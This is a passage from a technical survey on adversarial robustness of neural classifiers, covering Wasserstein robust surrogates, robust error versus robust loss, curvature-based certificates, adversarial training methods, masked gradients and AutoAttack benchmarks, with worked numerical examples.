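With many examples the bound is not exact, because it applies the worst example's rate to all of them. For the regression model with residuals 1.4 and 0.2 and $\rho = 1/9$, the bound is 2.04 and the true worst case is 1.78. The surrogate averages over the examples, so with exact searches and the best $\gamma$ it is never looser than the concave certificate. The rate function is a maximum over perturbed inputs, and computing it is as hard as computing the surrogate.

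Chu therefore proposes a relaxation, the adversarial score, for practical use. Each layer of a network gets a concave function that bounds how far its output can move when its input moves by $s$. Composing these functions gives a bound for the whole network without a search. For a single sigmoid unit the function is $\sigma(s/2) - \sigma(-s/2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. At $s = 1$ it is 0.245, close to the Lipschitz bound of 0.25. At $s = 8$ it is 0.96, while the Lipschitz bound is 2, even though a sigmoid's output cannot change by more than 1.

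The gain depends on units that saturate. For linear layers, ReLUs and cross-entropy, the score of each part is its Lipschitz constant times $s$, so a ReLU classifier trained with cross-entropy gets the ordinary product of layer constants. The linear classifier in the table gets 2.549 again.

Chu tested the score on 1,000 random points of Madrid's road network. A network with two layers of 16 tanh units predicted the shortest travel time from each point to the city centre, with absolute error as the loss. For budgets up to 0.001, the score was always lower than the Lipschitz certificate. It also fluctuated less during training than the gradient estimate. All three rose as the training loss fell, so the better-fitting networks were also more sensitive. The adversary could change travel times too, and each unit of change used 0.0001 of the budget, so the full budget allowed a change of 10 units.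 The experiment therefore tested a mixture of input and label shifts on a problem with two input variables, which is very different from image classification.

In a second experiment, on generalisation, Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with one-step attacks, using 2, 4 or 6 layers, different widths, and images of 196, 784 or 3,136 pixels, with ten runs for each attack budget. The gap between training and test accuracy did not rise sharply with depth or width, and it was larger for the smallest images than for the largest. This fits Chu's theory, in which the size of the network does not enter the generalisation bound directly. But to get this bound, the theory again requires the ball to contain the true distribution. Its budget scales as $n^{-1/m}$ for $n$ images and $m$ input variables, so with 1,000 images of 784 pixels it is still 99% of what it would be with a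 single image. Chu calls this dependence on dimension an open problem.

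## From average loss to errors and single predictions

These certificates all bound an average loss, but people who rely on a classifier usually want to know how often it will be wrong, or whether it can be wrong about a particular picture.

### From loss to error rate

A cross-entropy below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ guarantees a right answer, so every error costs at least that much. Correctly classified examples cannot bring the total down, because their loss is never negative. For any data distribution, therefore,

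$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average cross-entropy}}{\ln 2}.$$

This bound on the error rate also holds for the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball. If the certified worst-case loss is 0.05, the error rate is at most $0.05/0.693 = 7.2\%$ under any shift that the certificate covers.

The bound is tight only if every wrong answer is nearly a tie and every right answer is nearly certain. Real classifiers are often confidently wrong. An error that gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, as much as six or seven near-ties. Right answers also add to the loss, which loosens the bound further.

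The linear classifier with weights $(3, 4)$ and one data point at margin 3 illustrates both cases. Causing an error requires moving probability mass a distance of 0.6, at a transport cost of 0.36, so an average budget of $\rho$ is enough to move a fraction $\rho/0.36$ of the mass.

| $\sqrt\rho$ | Worst-case loss | Error rate the bound allows | True worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 7.0% | 0% |
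| 0.05 | 0.062 | 8.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.579 | 84% | 69% |

At small radii, almost all of the allowed error comes from the ordinary loss on an example that the classifier gets right.

Even a tight bound on the error rate would not guarantee that any particular input is classified correctly. With 10,000 test images, a bound of 7.2% allows up to 720 errors, which could occur on any of the images. The problem is worse because the perturbation budget is an average over all images, so the adversary may use all of it on one. At $\sqrt\rho = 0.05$, it could move a single image by $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.0025} = 5$, more than half the Euclidean norm of an average MNIST digit.

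### Does a lower robust loss mean a more robust classifier?

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a classifier with a lower worst-case loss than another can still be far less robust, even when both losses are computed exactly. The paper compares worst-case loss with robust error, which is the highest error rate that any distribution in the ball can cause. As in the surrogate, labels cannot change.

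Their first theorem asks which losses always rank classifiers in the same order as robust error, whatever the data, the radius and the two classifiers. The only such losses have the form

$$\ell = b_y + a \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the prediction is wrong}\}, \qquad a > 0,$$

where the offset $b_y$ may depend on the label but not on the prediction. Up to that offset, the loss has to be a multiple of the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

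The proof rules out all other losses by mixing examples. Suppose a loss depends on how confident a correct answer is, as cross-entropy does. One classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 99 images and 0.4 on the last one, where another class gets a higher probability, so it makes one error. Its average loss is 0.019. A second classifier gives the correct class 0.9 every time, so it makes no errors, but its average loss is 0.105. If small perturbations do not change either classifier's outputs, the first also has the lower robust loss and the higher robust error. Similar mixtures show that all errors must have the same loss, and that an error must add the same amount to the loss for every label.

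The second theorem shows how much robust loss and robust error can disagree. For cross-entropy and several other common losses, at any positive radius, there are data and two classifiers such that the first has the lower robust loss, even though its robust error is as close to 100% as desired and the second's is zero.

With ten classes, an example needs only one label. Suppose every image shows a 3 and two classifiers ignore the image, so no perturbation changes their predictions or losses. The first gives the 3 a probability of 0.49 and the 8 a probability of 0.51, so it is always wrong, with a loss of 0.71. The second gives the 3 a probability of 0.11 and each of the other nine digits about 0.099, so it is always right, but its loss is 2.21.

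With two classes, a right answer always has a loss of less than $\ln 2$ and a wrong one a loss of at least $\ln 2$, so a classifier can make more errors than another and still have a lower average loss only if at least one of them gets some images right and others wrong. For example, a classifier that gets 99 images wrong, each with a probability of 0.499 for the correct class, and gets one more right with near certainty has an average loss of 0.688. A classifier that gets all 100 right with a probability of 0.501 has an average loss of 0.691.

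These examples necessarily have high losses, because a robust error rate of $e$ implies a robust cross-entropy of at least $0.693e$. A classifier with a certified loss of 0.05 therefore cannot have near-total robust error, but it can still have 7% robust error and a lower loss than a less confident classifier with no robust error. This is an old problem with surrogate losses, and making the loss robust does not remove it. The first theorem also holds without any perturbation, so ordinary average cross-entropy does not rank classifiers by ordinary error either.

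The disagreement seems milder on real networks. Le and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with eight other networks on the CIFAR-10 test set, using attacks to estimate both quantities. They point to one of the eight that had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at every Wasserstein order they tested. They also found total reversals, in which one network had 100% error and the other none, but only by choosing a single suitable image for each pair of networks.

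A related problem affects the inner maximisation. Le and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Robey and others that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause an error, even if another allowed perturbation would. Suppose one altered image gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and each of nine rivals 0.089, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55. The network classifies the first correctly with a loss of 1.61 but misclassifies the second with a loss of 0.80. A perfect search for the highest loss returns the first image and misses the error. The loss bound remains valid, but counting errors only at the points such a search returns can make a network look more robust than it is.

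### Attacking the error rate directly

The zero-one loss ranks classifiers correctly, but it is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it jumps, so gradient ascent has no direction to follow. It is also not smooth, so no finite penalty makes the inner maximisation concave. When evaluating a trained network, however, the worst-case zero-one loss has a simple structure.

The adversary uses none of its budget on examples that the network already gets wrong. It has to move any other example to the nearest misclassified input, and a longer move uses more of the budget. To cause as many errors as possible, it starts with the example that needs the shortest move and continues in order of distance until the budget runs out, moving only a fraction of the last example's weight if necessary.

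Suppose four correctly classified images lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from the nearest error, and the radius is 0.1. If no image may move further than 0.1, only the first becomes an error, and the error rate is 25%. At Wasserstein order 2, the squared distances may add up to $4 \times 0.01 = 0.04$. Moving the first image uses 0.01 of this, and the remaining 0.03 is enough to move three quarters of the second image's mass, so the error rate is 44%. At order 1, the plain distances may add up to 0.4, which is enough to move the first two images and a quarter of the third, so the error rate is 56%.

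These distances are unknown for a deep network, so Le and colleagues estimate them by search. For each of the highest-scoring rival classes, their algorithm moves the image step by step in the direction that most raises the rival's score relative to the correct class's score. Once the prediction changes, it repeatedly halves the last step to find a point just across the boundary. A linear program then calculates how much of each example's mass to move to each of these points. Earlier attacks moved all of an example's mass to one point.

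They tested a ResNet-18 that correctly classifies 84.59% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, using a perturbation radius of $8/255$ in the maximum norm. The table gives its accuracy on points found by their own search and on points found by AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

| Budget of $8/255$ applies to | Points from AutoAttack | Points from the new search |
|---|---|---|
| each image separately | 55.5% | 58.5% |
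| the average, at order 2 | 35.0% | 25.2% |
| the average, at order 1 | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Running time | 104 minutes | 4 minutes |

AutoAttack is stronger when each image has its own limit, but the new search is stronger under an average budget, where finding the nearest error matters more than finding any error within a set distance. All the figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, since a better search could only lower them.

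The network's accuracy under attack therefore falls by more than half when the same radius limits the average perturbation at order 2 instead of the perturbation of each image. Much of that drop comes from images that need a perturbation slightly above the per-image limit, which the adversary can now use because it leaves the most robust images unchanged. Across ten CIFAR-10 networks, the new search reduced mean accuracy to 29.5% at order 2 and 18.0% at order 1. Robust accuracy measured with a per-image limit is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under the average budgets that the surrogate's certificate covers.

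### Consistency and calibration

Ranking is a strict requirement because it applies to any two classifiers, including bad ones. It may be enough that minimising the surrogate loss also minimises the error. A loss is consistent if, whenever the average loss of a sequence of classifiers approaches its lowest possible value, their error rate does too. Calibration is the same property at a single input whose label is random with a known probability.

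For ordinary two-class classification, a continuous loss that depends only on the margin has either both properties or neither. If the loss is convex and differentiable at zero, it has both exactly when its slope there is negative. The logistic loss has a negative slope at zero, so it is consistent even though it does not rank classifiers correctly.

This result does not hold under adversarial perturbations. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) prove that no convex margin loss is calibrated when an adversary can move each input by at most $\varepsilon$. Therefore, none is consistent for every data distribution.

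The difficulty arises where both labels are equally likely. A classifier does best there by predicting one class throughout the ball around the input, which gives an error rate of 50%. Under the logistic loss, the best score is zero, with a loss of 0.693 for either label. If the score instead varies between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ within the ball, the adversary can find a point with the wrong sign for either label, so the error rate is 100%. Yet the worst-case loss is only 0.698, within 0.005 of the minimum. As the variation shrinks towards zero, the worst-case loss approaches the minimum while the error rate stays at 100%.

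A suitable loss has to penalize indecision. Meunier and colleagues propose shifted losses such as $1/(1 + e^{m - \tau})$, where $m$ is the margin and $\tau$ a positive number. With $\tau = 1$, a score of zero gives a loss of 0.73 for either label, while a very decisive score gives an average loss of 0.5 over the two labels. Such losses are calibrated under attack, but the 2022 paper leaves open whether they are consistent. This loss is smooth and never exceeds 1, so it would fit the surrogate's theory well. It is about 1 for a confident error and 0.73 for a near-tie, which keeps it much closer to a count of errors than cross-entropy is. However, it is almost flat for badly misclassified examples, so gradient descent does little to correct them.

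Earlier work had reached different conclusions, partly because it defined errors differently. According to Meunier and colleagues, both a 2020 paper by Bao, Scott and Sugiyama and *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021), by Awasthi, Frank and others, count a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. With that convention, even ordinary consistency fails for convex losses. When both labels are equally likely for an input, a score of zero minimises the logistic loss but has an error rate of 100%. The two earlier papers also restrict the class of models, which further changes the problem. Le and colleagues count ties as errors too, but none of the numerical examples above contains a tie.

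Le and colleagues report that Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) characterised the losses that are consistent for every data distribution in adversarial binary classification, and that Frank (2026), under some assumptions, characterised the convex losses that are consistent for one given distribution.

The exception matters most for image classifiers. Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier makes no errors under attack at level $\varepsilon$, every loss calibrated in the ordinary sense is also consistent under attack. This requires well-separated classes, which is plausible for clear pictures and perturbations too small to see. Training with the logistic loss then leads to the right classifier if it comes close enough to the minimum over all possible functions. A real network can represent only some functions, and training may stop well short of the minimum, so comparing two trained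 networks still requires their error rates. The inequality with $\ln 2$ holds in every case.

### A certificate for one input from the surrogate

The average clears no single image, but the surrogate value of an image can. By definition, $\phi_\gamma(x_0)$ is at least the loss at any other input $x$ minus the price of going there, so

$$\ell(x) \;\le\; \phi_\gamma(x_0) + \gamma\|x - x_0\|_2^2.$$

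The prediction cannot change as long as the right-hand side is below $\ln 2$, which holds at every distance below $\sqrt{(\ln 2 - \phi_\gamma(x_0))/\gamma}$. If the true label is unknown, one can use the predicted class instead, but the certificate then guarantees only that the prediction is stable.

For the linear classifier at $\gamma = 3.2$, the surrogate is 0.054 and the certified distance is 0.45, while the true distance to the boundary is 0.6. At the penalty of 0.37 from the MNIST experiments, a surrogate value of 0.05 would certify a distance of 1.3 if the search had found the true maximum.

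Part of the gap in the linear case comes from the cross-entropy. The classifier's score is linear, but the loss curves sharply near the decision boundary, which raises the penalty. A prediction depends only on the scores, which can be much less curved than the loss.

### The curvature certificate

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, apply the same method to scores. Let $f(x)$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of one rival class. It is positive at the input $x_0$ and zero where the two classes tie. The distance $d$ to the nearest tie solves

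$$\tfrac12 d^2 = \min_{x:\, f(x) = 0} \tfrac12\|x - x_0\|_2^2.$$

The constraint $f(x) = 0$ describes a curved surface, which makes the problem hard. The standard remedy is to replace the constraint with a price $\eta \ge 0$ on the score difference and minimise the Lagrangian,

$$D(\eta) = \min_x \,\Bigl\{\tfrac12\|x - x_0\|_2^2 + \eta f(x)\Bigr\}.$$

At the nearest tie, $f$ is zero and the expression in braces equals $\tfrac12 d^2$. The minimum over all $x$ is at most this value. Any $\eta$ with $D(\eta) > 0$ therefore gives a lower bound on the distance, $d \ge \sqrt{2D(\eta)}$, provided $D(\eta)$ is the true minimum.

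Gradient descent finds the true minimum if $\eta \le 1/K$ and all the eigenvalues of the Hessian of $f$ lie between $-K$ and $K$ at every input. The squared distance then outweighs the curvature of $\eta f$, as in the surrogate. Dividing the objective by $-\eta$ turns the minimisation into maximising $-f(x) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|x - x_0\|_2^2$, so the penalty is $\gamma = 1/(2\eta)$ and the condition $\eta \le 1/K$ becomes $\gamma \ge K/2$.

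The last step is to choose the best $\eta$ by bisection. If the minimiser still has $f(x) > 0$, the search has not reached the boundary, so $\eta$ should rise. Otherwise it should fall. Singla and Feizi adjust $\eta$ up to 30 times, with up to 20 descent steps each time.

Along the worst direction, the linear classifier has $f = 3 - 5t$ at distance $t$, so the boundary is at $t = 0.6$. For a given $\eta$, the minimiser is $t = 5\eta$. This gives $t = 0.5$ at $\eta = 0.1$, which is short of the boundary, and $t = 1$ at $\eta = 0.2$, which is past it. At $\eta = 0.12$ the minimiser is exactly on the boundary, and $D(\eta) = \tfrac12 \times 0.6^2 = 0.18$.

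The answer is exact whenever the minimiser lands on the boundary, as it does here. Because that point is a tie, the distance to it cannot be less than $d$, and duality shows that it cannot be more. This proves that the point is the closest adversarial example for this rival class. If $\eta$ reaches its limit of $1/K$ before the minimiser reaches the boundary, the result is only a lower bound.

Singla and Feizi use the distance from $x_0$ to the final point as their certificate. In the inexact case, this certificate is smaller than the bound $\sqrt{2D(\eta)}$ that the same calculation proves. The difference is large if $K$ is too high, as the linear example shows if we treat its curvature, which is zero, as unknown. The true distance is 0.6 throughout.

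| Curvature bound $K$ | Distance to the final point | $\sqrt{2D(\eta)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.592 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.240 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.077 |

### Bounding the curvature of a network

Everything depends on $K$, which has to hold at every input. Singla and Feizi write the Hessian of a score as a sum with one term for each hidden layer, because a network bends only at its activation functions. How much layer $i$ contributes depends on how sharply its units bend, how strongly the input drives them, and how much they affect the final score:

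$$K = h \sum_{i} r_i^2\, s_i.$$

Here $h$ is the largest second derivative of the activation function, which is 0.096 for the sigmoid and 0.77 for tanh. The number $r_i$ bounds how fast the inputs to layer $i$'s units change with $x$. For the first layer, it is the operator norm of the weight matrix, the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. Each later layer multiplies it by the norm of that layer's matrix and by the steepest slope of the activation function. The number $s_i$ bounds the effect of any single unit in layer $i$ on the score difference, and is the result of multiplying the absolute values of the later weights. Computing the bound therefore requires only matrix products and norms, with no search over inputs.

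The bound gets looser with depth because it multiplies the norms of successive weight matrices, as if the directions that one matrix stretches most were also the ones that the next stretches most, which is rarely true. If every matrix has norm 4 and the units are tanh, whose steepest slope is 1, $r_i$ is 4, 16 and 64 for the first three layers, and the formula squares these numbers. For a four-layer sigmoid network trained on MNIST without curvature control, the bound averaged 343,582, while the largest curvature measured at test images averaged 87. With two layers, the figures were 72 and 7.

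Since the formula is differentiable almost everywhere, training can lower its value. Singla and Feizi add a small multiple of $K$ to the loss. With a multiplier of 0.01, the bound for the four-layer network fell to 10.2 and the measured curvature to 1.7. Accuracy on unaltered images dropped only from 98.2% to 97.8%.

Lower curvature also helps with the search for attacks. To find the worst perturbation within a fixed distance, Singla and Feizi minimise $f$ plus a penalty on squared distance, and adjust the penalty until the solution lies on the edge of the allowed ball. If the penalty is large enough to make the problem convex, that solution is provably the worst perturbation for the chosen rival class. At a Euclidean distance of 0.5, this proof held for 5% of MNIST inputs on a two-layer network without curvature control, and for none with three or four layers. With enough curvature control,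 it held for all inputs at each depth, but accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points with two layers, 0.9 with three and 3 with four.

On small networks, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly at a useful distance if training keeps the curvature low. The closest adversarial example is harder to find. On the curvature-controlled networks, the method found an example and proved it was the closest for 44% of inputs with two layers, 23% with three and 20% with four.

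### Results in 2020

Singla and Feizi trained on the worst perturbations and also penalised curvature. They report certified accuracy on MNIST for fully connected networks with 1,024 units in each hidden layer.

| Layers | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at distance 1.58 | Best interval-based method at 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 69.8% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 57.8% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 53.2% | 44.7% |

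A Euclidean distance of 1.58 is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.056. At distance 0.5, the certified accuracies were 93% to 96%. CIFAR-10 was much harder for these simple networks. With curvature control but no training on perturbed images, they classified 45% to 50% of the test images correctly, and their certified accuracies at distance 0.5 were 18% to 27%.

These figures are incomplete because, by default, the certificate is computed only against the class with the second-highest score. Another class can have a lower score at $x_0$ but a closer boundary, so proving that the prediction cannot change requires the smallest distance over all nine classes other than the predicted one. For the two-layer sigmoid network, the mean certificate was 1.55 against the second-highest class and 2.00 against a random one, so the second-highest class is usually the closest, but not necessarily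 for a given image.

Computing one certificate on a CPU, with images in batches, took about 0.2 seconds for a network with two sigmoid layers, 0.5 for three and 0.8 for four. Checking all nine other classes for 10,000 test images would therefore have taken about 20 hours with the four-layer network.

One can also bound the curvature only near the input, which is enough for the certificate. This raised the mean certificate from 0.50 to 0.58 for an ordinary two-layer network but made little difference for networks with controlled curvature. A simple extension to deeper networks brought no significant gain.

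### Curvature bounds since 2020

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, by Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, replaces the search with a formula. If the margin between the two scores is $f(x_0)$, the gradient of $f$ has length $g$ at $x_0$, and $K$ bounds the curvature, then no tie lies closer than

$$\frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2K f(x_0)}}{K}.$$

The formula assumes that $f$ falls as fast as its gradient allows and curves downwards as sharply as $K$ allows. For a margin of 3 and a gradient of 5, the distance is 0.42 at $K = 10$ and 0.20 at $K = 100$. The full search can give a larger distance with the same $K$ because it uses the network's actual scores away from $x_0$, but the formula needs only one gradient for each rival class.

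The competing approach divides the margin by a bound on the steepest slope of $f$, without using curvature. If that bound is 10, the certified distance in this example is 0.3, which is smaller than the curvature formula gives at $K = 10$ but larger than it gives at $K = 100$. Multiplying the slopes of the layers to get such a bound takes little computation, but Brau and colleagues describe the result as overly pessimistic, for much the same reason that the curvature bound is loose in deep networks.

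Entesari and colleagues also extend the curvature bound to convolutional networks, and to residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input. They build it up one layer at a time. When a function $u$ feeds into a function $v$, the curvature of the whole is at most

$$(\text{slope of } v)\times(\text{curvature of } u) + (\text{curvature of } v)\times(\text{slope of } u)^2.$$

If the network's design keeps every slope at or below 1, the curvature bound is the sum of the layers' own curvatures, so it no longer multiplies with depth. On a six-layer MNIST network, the bound certified larger distances than Singla and Feizi's when both used the same search.

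On CIFAR-10, a six-layer fully connected network trained with this bound classified 62.1% of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 52.1% at a Euclidean distance of $36/255$ and 29.2% at $108/255$. The same architecture trained with a Lipschitz method reached 42.7% and 12.6% at those distances. In a convolutional network built from layers with slopes of at most 1, adding curvature control raised certified accuracy at $36/255$ by less, from 45.0% to 46.6%, and lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2%.

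The distances are small. A perturbation of $36/255$ spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image changes each number by 0.0025, less than one step of an 8-bit image file.

The same bound can also prove that an attack will succeed, by assuming that the curvature hinders the attack as much as $K$ allows. For one network with 56.2% ordinary accuracy, the certificates proved 47.2% of test images robust at $36/255$, and proved that an attack exists for another 6.5%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 47.2% and 49.7%. But a standard gradient attack had already reduced accuracy to 48.5%, so the attack certificates did not narrow the range for this network.

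*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the Hessian layer by layer for networks with limited slopes, to help prove that a controller keeps a physical system stable. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) bounds how fast the Hessian changes and uses that bound to replace the worst-case constant $K$ with the actual curvature at the input. This should help most where $K$ is far above the local curvature, but the bound on the Hessian's change is again a product of bounds on the layers.

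Certificates based on slopes have scaled to much larger networks than the curvature results above, which come from networks with at most a few million parameters. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends slope-based certificates to models with billions of parameters, whereas in earlier attempts the gains levelled off quickly as models grew. It uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so keep the slope bound tight, and it replaces convolutions with an operation that shifts the image and takes little compute.

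All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can invalidate a certificate based on slopes, even if a formally verified program computes the certificate exactly. Someone who controls the weights can make such a program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard distances. For fully connected networks, Murray's method accounts for rounding and takes milliseconds per input on a CPU. The proofs behind the robust surrogate and the curvature certificate do not account for rounding.

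## Adversarial training without guarantees, and how the surrogate compares in experiments

Most robust image classifiers have no certificate. Researchers train them on images perturbed by an attack, then measure their accuracy on attacked test images. This adversarial training is the main alternative to the robust surrogate. The computation it requires and its effectiveness depend on how the attack searches for a perturbation.

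### One gradient step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient method in 2014. It treats the loss near an input as a flat, tilted plane and finds the best move on that plane. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the plane rises by $g^\top\delta$ for a perturbation $\delta$. The largest rise within the limit $\varepsilon$ comes from

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \quad\text{(Euclidean norm)}, \qquad \delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g) \quad\text{(maximum norm)}.$$

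Under the maximum norm, every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The change that caused the panda to be classified as a gibbon was a step of this kind with $\varepsilon = 0.007$.

For a linear classifier, this is the true worst perturbation. In a deep network, the loss can rise and then fall along the gradient direction. Suppose the loss at distance $t$ along the gradient is $1 - 5(t - 0.2)^2$. It starts at 0.8 and peaks at 1 when $t = 0.2$. The fast gradient method goes straight to $t = 0.5$, where the loss is only 0.55, lower than with no attack.

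### Many small steps

Projected gradient training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made the standard method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many short steps instead. For each training example it works as follows:

1. Start at the example, or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a short step of fixed length in the best direction for the chosen norm.
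4. If the total perturbation now exceeds the limit, move it back to the nearest allowed one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights on the result.

The fourth step is the projection. The perturbation $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a Euclidean norm of 1, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the projection halves it to $(0.3, 0.4)$. Under the maximum norm, the projection clips each entry to 0.5 and gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. On the curved loss above, two steps of length 0.1 reach the peak, where the gradient is zero and the search stops.

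*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) trains on CIFAR-10 with 10 steps of $2/255$ within a maximum-norm limit of $8/255$, and on MNIST with 40 steps of 0.01 within a limit of 0.3.

Each step needs another gradient, which accounts for almost all the extra time. We again assume that an ordinary update takes three units of computation and a gradient with respect to the input takes two.

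| Training method | Gradients per update | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Fast gradient | 2 | 1.7 |
| Projected gradient, 10 steps | 11 | 7.7 |
| Projected gradient or WRM, 15 steps | 16 | 11 |

### Single-step training and its sudden failures

Single-step training looks efficient in the table, but for several years researchers thought it did not work. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that it can work if the step starts from a random point within the perturbation limit. In six minutes, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 45% accuracy under projected gradient attacks at $8/255$, about what much slower multi-step training had achieved.

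Wong and colleagues also found out why earlier attempts had failed. Training can go well for many epochs (passes through the training data), and then, within a single epoch, accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to about zero while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. They called this catastrophic overfitting. It can happen when the loss is curved, as in the example above. Training only lowers the loss at the point where the single step lands, so the loss can bend downwards there and still have a peak between the original image and that point. Their remedy was to run a multi-step attack on a few training images from time to time and stop training when accuracy under that attack drops.

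### Masked gradients and broken defences

A gradient attack can also fail because the gradient rounds to zero. For example, multiplying the weights $(3, 4)$ of the linear classifier by 100 changes none of its predictions, and an input with an original margin of 3 is still 0.6 away from the nearest error. But the input's margin is now 300 and its loss is about $10^{-130}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient rounds to zero too, so a fast gradient or projected gradient attack has no direction to follow, and the classifier wrongly appears perfectly robust.

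Something similar happened with defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in 2015. It inflated a network's scores, and the success rate of a known attack fell from 95% to below 0.5% on one network. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the scores instead of the probabilities and succeeded every time.

Researchers call such effects masked or obfuscated gradients. A defence may cause them by rounding the pixel values, which makes the gradient zero or meaningless, or by altering each input at random, which changes the gradient's direction every time. Attackers can replace the rounding with a smooth function when they compute gradients, and can average over the random changes. In *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers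 broke six of these completely and one partially. Projected gradient training was one of the two defences that did not rely on them.

Adversarial training can itself mask gradients, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. The amount by which measured robust accuracy exceeds true robust accuracy therefore depends on the skill and patience of whoever ran the attack.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

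In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack to make the test depend less on that skill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are projected gradient searches that adapt their step size. One of these increases the cross-entropy, and the other increases a ratio of score differences that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth tries random changes and uses only the network's scores, so masked gradients cannot stop it.

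Measured accuracy can differ greatly between attacks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Its accuracy was 14.8% under a projected gradient attack but only 0.2% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack is slow. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, measured 175 seconds for 100 images on a ResNet-18 and 2,369 seconds on the much larger WideResNet-70-16. At those rates, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 take about 5 hours on the small network and 66 on the large one. AutoAttack also runs the same set of attacks on every defence, so a defence that resists it may still fall to an attack designed for that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in 2020 by designing a separate attack for each.

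RobustBench is a public ranking of robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its two main tests on CIFAR-10 limit perturbations to $8/255$ in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. In 2023 Bai and colleagues found that leading networks in the ranking averaged 57.7% on the first test and 75.8% on the second. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.7% and 84.9% that year by adding images from a generative model to the training data. In 2024 Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised maximum-norm accuracy to about 74% with larger networks and more generated images. They estimated that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, partly because some attacked images no longer match their labels. People also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly.

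So even these networks, which took years of work and a great deal of computation, misclassified about a quarter of the attacked images. AutoAttack cannot establish how much of the remaining three quarters is truly robust.

### WRM's first test: points inside and outside a ring

In their first experiment, Sinha and colleagues sampled points in the plane from a normal distribution and labelled each one by whether its distance from the origin was below or above $\sqrt 2$. They removed the points near this border, leaving an empty ring between the classes, with 70% of the remaining points in the inner class. The network had two hidden layers, of four and two units.

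A robust boundary should lie towards the outer edge of the empty ring, because more points need protection on the inside. It should also be round, since the data look the same in every direction. WRM pushed the boundary further out than ordinary training or fast gradient training. Its boundary was also nearly round with ELU units, but lopsided with ReLU units, for which the method has no guarantee. The other two methods produced lopsided boundaries with both kinds of unit.

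The experiment illustrates what smoothness contributes, since the same algorithm produced a better-shaped boundary when its inner search was reliable. It provides little evidence about images, where nobody knows what the right boundary looks like.

### The comparison on handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST and a small network with three convolutional layers, ELU units and one fully connected layer. Sinha and colleagues compared WRM with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training: the fast gradient method, a version that repeats it in smaller steps, and projected gradient training. All the iterative methods took 15 steps in both training and attacks.

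A fair comparison needs adversaries of equal strength, but WRM penalizes the distance its adversary moves an image, while the other methods limit it. The WRM paper therefore trained WRM first, with a penalty of 0.37, and measured the average squared distance that its adversary moved the training images. It used the square root of this average as the Euclidean limit for the other methods. An adversary that always uses the full limit then has the same average transport cost as WRM's adversary, though WRM's can move some images further than others.

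All the methods classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly, so robustness at this level barely reduced ordinary accuracy. Under projected gradient attacks, every adversarial method made fewer errors than ordinary training, and WRM made the fewest. Both results held for attacks in the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm, only the first of which the adversarial methods had trained against.

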